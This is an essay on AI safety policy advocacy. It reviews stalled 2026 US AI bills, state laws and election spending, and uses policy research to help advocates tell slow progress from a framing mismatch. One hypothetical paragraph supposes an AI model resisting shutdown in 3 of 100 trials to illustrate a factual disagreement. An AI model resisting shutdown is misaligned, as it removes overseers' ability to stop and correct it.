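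The election spending is also hard to interpret. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favours stricter rules and gets some of its money from Anthropic, spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which favours light rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Leading the Future had the higher win rate (85 percent against 59), but many of its candidates were in safe seats. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a primary in which Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Scott Wiener won a seat in the House.

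The old Congress still had time to act, and Obernolte had hoped to combine his bills for a floor vote in December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that his June draft covered so many subjects that it would have gone to as many as eight committees, so he and Trahan split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, the bill with the rules on catastrophic risk, had gone to a different committee and was still waiting for a hearing.

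Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the Kill Switch Act was also still in committee on 26 November, though Lieu wanted a vote before January. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

The short calendar only partly explains why the AI bills didn't pass. Senators introduced a bill to speed up permits for energy projects in September, and the House sent it to Trump on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favour. Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026), a hostile account, quotes a campaign group's complaint that the bill skipped the usual Senate hearings. So Congress could pass a disputed bill in three months when enough members of both parties wanted it and expected the president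 to sign. The AI bills had sponsors from both parties, but they lacked that wider support and the expectation that the president would sign.

They also disagreed with each other over whether federal rules should replace state ones. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed to it, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The election made her less dependent on Republican votes in the House, so it may have weakened the most developed bipartisan bill while making a law of some kind more likely.

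Democrats will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which would require at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI, and some incoming committee chairs lobbied against a select committee because it would take away part of their jurisdiction. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents quickly and tell Congress what it finds. In Birkland's terms, they are organising in advance to interpret the next focusing event.

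### Laws in the states

Almost all the lasting American law in this record is state law. California added its two audit laws in 2026, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after a technology trade group asked him to veto it. The states also did not wait for a breach to act. California's SB 53 and New York's law both came before the Hugging Face attack.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a bill much like SB 53, requiring published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It passed a House committee unanimously. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate, plausibly because of the letter, though senators may have had other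 reasons. Republican voters didn't seem to mind Fiefia's bill. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

Utah had a recognised problem, a drafted remedy that another state had already enacted, and a sponsor from the governing party, but it lacked the White House's approval. Democrats will hold 30 governorships from January, including six they took from Republicans, and full control of six more state governments, so a letter from this White House will carry less weight in more states. If enacted, Trahan's revision would protect any stricter rules those states pass, whereas Obernolte's original would block new state duties in the areas that SB 53 covers.

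## Telling slow groundwork from a mismatched problem definition

The White House stated its objection to Doug Fiefia's Utah bill in a letter, so his supporters have a good idea of what went wrong. Most advocates have less information. Officials meet them politely and ask sensible questions, but two years later no law has passed.

A campaign that is going well can still have many polite meetings before any policy action. The officials may be learning the subject and getting to know the proposal, so that some will act when an election or an accident gives them the chance. A campaign with a mismatched problem definition looks much the same from outside, but its officials have never connected the advocates' problem with anything they consider their job, and another hundred meetings may not change that. Being polite takes officials little effort in either case, so advocates can't tell from meetings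 and kind words whether to carry on or define the problem differently.

Two other explanations fit the same record, and neither is a reason to redefine the problem. Officials may accept the problem but be unable to overcome organised opponents. Or they may have understood the advocate and reasonably decided to work on something else.

### Disagreements that evidence can't settle

Rein and Schön (1991), in *Frame-reflective policy discourse*, describe long-running policy controversies, such as those over nuclear arms and welfare, that evidence seldom resolves. Each side's frame combines facts with values, theories and interests, so the two sides also "disagree about the nature of their disagreements". An election or a bargain may settle a controversy for a while, or the controversy may disappear and come back in a different form.

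Suppose researchers report that an AI model resisted being shut down in 3 of 100 trials. An official had assumed that these systems always shut down when told to. She asks whether the trials were realistic and wants them repeated. If the model then shut down in all of 10,000 better trials, the campaigner who showed her the result ought to worry less too. Their disagreement is about a fact, and both accept the same test of it.

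A second official thinks of AI mainly as an industry that his country is losing. He thinks the 3 trials show a fault for the manufacturer to fix, and he wants to know how many data centres the neighbouring countries are building. More trials won't help, because neither result bears on the problem as he sees it. The campaigner may go home thinking that he doubts the danger, while he thinks that she opposes economic growth.

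Evidence of progress can fail to persuade people who define the problem differently, as a Dutch inquiry found in the early 2000s. Parliament had set up a committee to find out why the country's policy on integrating immigrants had failed. *Building Bridges Across Frames* (Scholten and Van Nispen, 2008) describes how the committee commissioned a research institute to review the evidence, which showed progress in education and work. The committee concluded that integration had been a total or partial success. Leading politicians rejected this because the committee had said little about culture and religion, which had become the centre of the debate. Critics also accused the institute's experts of bias, since some had apparently helped to make the policy.

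Parliament nevertheless adopted many of the committee's practical recommendations. Officials can therefore adopt an advocate's measures without accepting her account of the problem. For example, a government may require AI companies to report serious incidents because it is worried about loss of control, or only because it is worried about hospital computers.

An advocate can check for a frame conflict by asking an official what finding would change his mind and answering the same question herself. If they name the same finding, more evidence could help. Rein and Schön recommend "frame reflection", in which people state their frames openly and try to see the problem from the other side. That is good advice for parties who both want to end a dispute, but a busy official with no dispute to end may see no reason to take part.

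### Opponents and full diaries

Organised opposition is easiest to recognise when a bill gets a long way and then stops. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) describe an American bill to let doctors bargain collectively with health insurers. It passed the House by 276 to 136, but business groups and insurers strongly opposed it, and no senator would sponsor a companion bill. Senate Democrats also reportedly didn't want to give the bill's sponsor, who was running against one of their colleagues, a success to campaign on.

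Opponents can also win by doing nothing, because most proposals die for lack of attention. They know this, so they often wait to act until a proposal starts to advance. Baumgartner and colleagues found that about a quarter of the groups seeking change met no active opposition, and they consider the absence of opposition a good predictor of failure. An advocate who sees no opponents therefore can't conclude that nobody would oppose her proposal and that only her message is at fault.

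The clinical social workers in the same study had no active opponents. Changes to Medicare, the American health programme for older people, had ended their separate payments for counselling nursing home patients, apparently by mistake. They had a precise problem, a simple remedy and two allies on the relevant subcommittee. But restoring the payments would have cost money, other professions were also asking for relief, and one advocate said it was hard to explain in two minutes what clinical social workers do. Congress did not restore the payments. Its members could understand the problem and still consider other matters more important.

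Money explains less about why lobbying succeeds or fails than advocates often assume. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, partly because rich groups tended to face other rich groups. One side had a large advantage on only 19 of the 98 issues. Defenders of the existing policy had that advantage on seven of the 19, and policy changed on only one of those seven. AI may also be an issue where one side has a large advantage, at least in Britain, where companies have had far more meetings with ministers than campaigners have.

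Opposition from the president's administration made a bigger difference. The administration defended the existing policy on 18 issues, and significant change followed within two years on only one. In the researchers' statistical model, this opposition cut the chance of change over two years from 24 to 6 percent. So if an American campaign for binding AI rules fails while the White House opposes them, the failure is little evidence about whether the campaign framed the problem well.

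### How long policy change takes

These figures come from an unusually good sample. Baumgartner and colleagues chose organisations at random from federal lobbying records, giving more weight to the most active, and asked each one's lobbyist to name the issue they had worked on most recently. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed the issues for four years. The sample therefore included obscure and hopeless causes that a historian would have missed.

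After two years, policy had not changed at all on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it still had not changed on 58. On 62 issues, lobbying began before the two-year period in which the researchers first studied the issue and continued after it, which they count as at least six years of effort. A proposal to fund hearing tests for newborns circulated in Congress for a decade before it became part of a larger law.

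Of the 98 issues, 31 percent changed in the first two years. Only 10 of the remaining 68, or 15 percent, changed in the next two, perhaps because the easier cases had already succeeded. If that two-year rate held, more than a third of the original 98 would still be unchanged after ten years. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that waiting doesn't by itself make success more likely.

When change came, it was often large. After four years, 27 issues had seen significant change and 13 modest change. A lack of small victories is therefore not a reliable sign that a campaign is failing.

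The sample is a limited guide to AI because most of these issues concerned adjustments to existing American programmes, and lobbyists were already pushing most of them through Congress. A campaign on a subject new to officials might take longer.

An advocate who diagnoses a mismatch will want to reframe the issue. According to its publisher, Schön and Rein's book *Frame Reflection* (1995) argues that reframing can succeed where appeals to facts fail. But Baumgartner and colleagues found that the dominant way of discussing an issue changed on only 4 of the 98 they studied, and on 3 of these only partly. The one complete change concerned a tax on telephone bills. Phone companies wanted to abolish it, but legislators began to talk about the revenue instead because the economy had weakened, not because someone had found a clever slogan. However, the researchers did not study how issues get their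 first frame. Officials have discussed advanced AI for only a few years, so its frame may be easier to change now than in ten years.

### Why successful campaigns mislead

In their evaluation of ControlAI, lgonza and a co-author compare the group with eight other British campaigns. Four of those campaigns suggest how long it takes to build support and what that support leads to.

| Campaign | Support | Time | What supporters did |
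|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth, 2005) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years from launch to the Climate Change Act | Signed a parliamentary motion with no legal force |
| Zero Hour (2020) | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| Results UK (1986) | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Joined all-party groups |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Over 130 MPs at its peak, 49 after the 2024 election | 15 years | Endorsed broad environmental principles |

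The Big Ask is the most useful comparison for an impatient campaigner. The campaign started in May 2005 and persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and the bill became law in November 2008. Anyone judging the campaign after 16 months would have found no government bill. ControlAI had been approaching parliamentarians for roughly that long when lgonza and the co-author evaluated it.

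Zero Hour's record shows why a count of supporters says little about the chance of a law. The campaign gathered 246 parliamentarians, and the evaluation credits it with no legislation. (The evaluation also gives the Conservative Environment Network's current support as 80, without reconciling this with the 49.)

lgonza and the co-author chose the eight for variety in method, size and political setting. They also say that all eight were "well known and relatively successful". That makes them a demanding standard for speed, but a poor guide to the odds. Suppose 100 campaigns each win 100 signatures within 18 months, and 10 of them end in a law. People remember those 10. An evaluator who studies them will find that successful campaigns gathered signatures quickly, and will miss the 90 that gathered them just as quickly and failed.

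The comparison cases also had a head start. By 2005 most British politicians accepted that climate change was real, so Friends of the Earth only had to persuade them of a remedy. A fairer comparison would take every parliamentary motion from one year that won more than 100 signatures, including the forgotten ones, and count how many led to a law within ten years. Parliament publishes these motions, so a researcher with enough time could do this.

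### What to look for

The four explanations lead to different expectations about what officials do when no advocate is in the room.

| Question | Slow groundwork | Framing mismatch | Organised opposition | Reasonable lower ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials restate the problem unprompted? | More of them can each year | They describe a different problem | Yes, often in public | Yes, if someone raises it |
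| Do they act without being asked? | A few do, then more | Only on the different problem | Yes, and someone stops them | Rarely |
| Does a department accept ownership? | One begins to assign staff | Each says it belongs to another | One tries, and leaders overrule it | One does, with little money |
| Does the remedy fit their powers? | Increasingly, as advocates revise it | Often not | Yes | Yes, but it takes too much time |
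| Does support survive turnover? | Some successors take it up | It leaves with the person | Yes, and so do the opponents | There is little to lose |
| What do they do after an event? | Ask for the advocates' draft | Treat it as some other problem | Propose the remedy and meet the same opponents | Quickly move the issue up the list |

A signature on a prepared statement doesn't show that an official can restate the problem, because somebody else wrote the words. A better test is to ask her a month later what worries her about AI. If she says that companies may build systems nobody can switch off, the briefing worked. If she says deepfakes, she has replaced the advocate's problem with one she recognises, and the advocate might start a better explanation from there.

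Unprompted action is the most informative sign and the easiest to exaggerate. García Martínez reports that lawmakers' public statements about superintelligence brought in people whom ControlAI had never contacted. If that is right, it is good evidence against a mismatch. A list of those people, with dates and what each did, would let others check the claim. Questions and amendments that ControlAI helped to prepare shouldn't count as unprompted.

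Ownership of an issue can also mislead. In *Primary and secondary reframing*, Rein describes how one policy area passes work to another, which then does it according to its own goals. If a cyber security agency is made responsible for loss of control, its staff may turn the subject into one of software flaws and stolen passwords. An advocate can check for this by looking at what the responsible team is working on a year later. The UK's AI Security Institute passes this test fairly well, since it went on studying loss of control after ministers changed its name and emphasis.

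A remedy that doesn't fit an official's powers is a smaller problem than a disagreement over how to frame the issue. García Martínez contrasts superintelligence with a poor bus service, which a lawmaker knows how to address. If officials can restate the problem accurately but don't know what to do about it, the advocate should keep the problem definition and either change the request or find officials with more power.

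A bad election removes supporters of good and bad campaigns alike, so the Conservative Environment Network's losses don't show that its framing was wrong. An advocate can learn more from whether any of those supporters' successors continue the work before anyone has briefed them, and whether civil servants raise the issue with them.

Events are the test that advocates can influence least. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress introduced bills on loss of control, which a mismatched problem definition can't easily explain, at least for those members. The bills then gained cosponsors slowly, which fits opposition or a lower priority better than a mismatch. In Britain, ministers came to accept loss of control as a problem for government but still refused to ban superintelligence. Officials may accept a danger and reject the proposed remedy, or need more time to consider it, so advocates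 should assess the response to each claim separately.

### Judging a campaign before it succeeds

Funders of advocacy have to decide whether to keep paying for it before they know how it will end. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), by political scientist Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, a former policy director at a large foundation, discusses this difficulty. It compares the American campaigns for health care reform and for limits on greenhouse gases. Both spent more than a decade and a great deal of money, and both won over some businesses. In 2010 Congress passed the health law, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt suggest that the difference may have been mostly luck. If so, even the final result is weak evidence about which campaign did better work.

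They also distrust interim goals, such as a certain number of cosponsors or a first victory in one state. An early win may depend on local conditions or mobilize the opposition. A small law may convince politicians that they have dealt with the subject and exhaust the people who campaigned for it. A campaign can also miss its goal and still make progress. The Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution failed, but they argue that its supporters achieved much of their aim through the courts.

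Teles and Schmitt want funders to judge advocates more than particular campaigns. They say funders should ask whether an organisation notices changes in politics, drops tactics that have stopped working, and has the respect of people in its field. Funders should also assess all their grants together over many years, because a few large successes can justify many failures. Teles and Schmitt compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who learns by combining unreliable reports, even lies, from people with their own motives.

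This is sensible for a foundation with fifty grants, but it doesn't help a single group decide whether to change its message. An evaluator who is close enough to advocates to earn their trust may also share their view of the problem, and so be less likely to notice that officials don't. Teles and Schmitt accept that people judge their friends too generously and their rivals too harshly. Interviews with legislative aides who have no stake in AI safety would help correct for both problems.

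Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes a framework that tries to make such judgements more systematic by rating a proposed campaign on nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing. The framework is meant to supplement expert judgement. Even a rough score is useful because people can later compare it with what happened.

### How much 16 months can show

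The following numbers are invented. A group thinks its campaign is equally likely to be slow groundwork or a framing mismatch, and it ignores other explanations for now. It can update these odds as an official weighing a warning would, by comparing how likely the evidence is under each explanation.

The group defines unprompted action as at least three officials starting work on loss of control, for example by drafting an amendment or assigning staff, when no advocate has asked them to.

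| Evidence | Chance under groundwork | Chance under mismatch | Probability of groundwork afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 50% |
| No law after 16 months | 95% | 99% | 49% |
| No law, but unprompted action | 40% | 5% | 88% |
| No law and no unprompted action | 60% | 95% | 38% |

The last two rows give the chances of seeing or not seeing unprompted action when there is no law. The lack of a law tells us little, because almost no campaign gets one in 16 months. Unprompted action multiplies the odds of slow groundwork by eight, because officials seldom volunteer for work on a problem they don't recognise.

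Seeing no unprompted action is weaker evidence than seeing some, since even good groundwork often produces none this early. But the evidence accumulates. If the group saw none in two more 16-month periods, and each period were independent evidence, the probability of groundwork would fall to about 20 percent. The real fall would probably be smaller, because whatever kept officials from acting in one period may well last into the next.

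The result depends heavily on the strict definition. Suppose the group also counts friendly remarks in speeches, and 30 percent of mismatched campaigns receive them. The same observation would then raise the probability of groundwork to only 56 percent.

Officials who accept a problem may act on it unprompted both during slow groundwork and in the face of organised opposition, so unprompted action can't be used to tell the two apart either. To do that, the group would have to follow each amendment and find out who stopped it and where.

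### Deciding in advance when to change course

A group can guard against wishful thinking by writing down, before it starts, which results would make it change course and what it would then change. A plan to "review progress next year" doesn't do this, because it allows the group to carry on whatever the results are.

One rule could test whether officials understand the group's explanation. After its first 50 briefings, the group has someone who wasn't there ask each official what worries them about AI, and it rewrites the explanation if fewer than five mention loss of control. If a good explanation would lead 20 percent of officials to mention it and a bad one 5 percent, the group would discard a good explanation about 2 percent of the time and catch a bad one about 90 percent of the time. If it instead asked only the first five officials and gave up when none mentioned loss of control,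 it would discard a good explanation about a third of the time.

Under another rule, the group could change its request or approach a different department if nobody has acted unprompted after two years. A third rule could apply after an event that the group has described beforehand, such as an AI agent causing damage that its developer can't quickly stop. If officials treat the event only as ordinary crime or a software fault, and none of them asks for the group's draft, the group would reconsider its definition of the problem. The group has to describe the event beforehand because otherwise it can always say that the event was the wrong kind.

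The rules put easy changes before hard ones. García Martínez makes a similar distinction between the essential parts of a policy and the parts an advocate can concede. Her example is carbon pricing, where a campaigner who thinks either a tax or tradable permits would work can concede one to gain support for the other. An AI group could also decide early on that it will bargain over deadlines and penalties but not over naming loss of control.

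Groups can give up too soon. Supporters of hearing tests for babies made the same basic argument for ten years, and a four-year deadline for passing a law would have ended their campaign. Early advice is also often based on the opinions of very few people, as ControlAI found with the word "extinction". When García Martínez hears that a message won't work, she asks whether that opinion comes from two people, five or twenty.

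The opposite mistake is to call every failure groundwork. Baumgartner and colleagues followed reformers who wanted to reduce racial bias in American criminal justice but made no progress in Washington during the study. The researchers note that some of the ideas had entered professional discussion, and ask "who knows what impact these ideas may have" in future. That is a fair question for a scholar, but a campaigner could ask it after any defeat. According to the website Laetus in Praesens, Schön thought that people who are attached enough to a frame can fit any evidence into it. An advocate this attached can treat a minister's interest as progress, his silence as softening up, and his refusal as proof that the message has begun to threaten someone.

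Which mistake is worse depends partly on how soon the danger might arrive. A group that expects very capable systems within five years would have little time to change course after spending four years on a problem definition that officials can't use. But a group that changes its message every six months will confuse its supporters and never collect enough evidence about any version. A group can reduce both risks by testing a new explanation in a randomly chosen fifth of its meetings and keeping the old one for the rest. It should also ask someone outside the campaign to apply the rules, since staff who have spent two years on a message will usually find a reason to continue with it.
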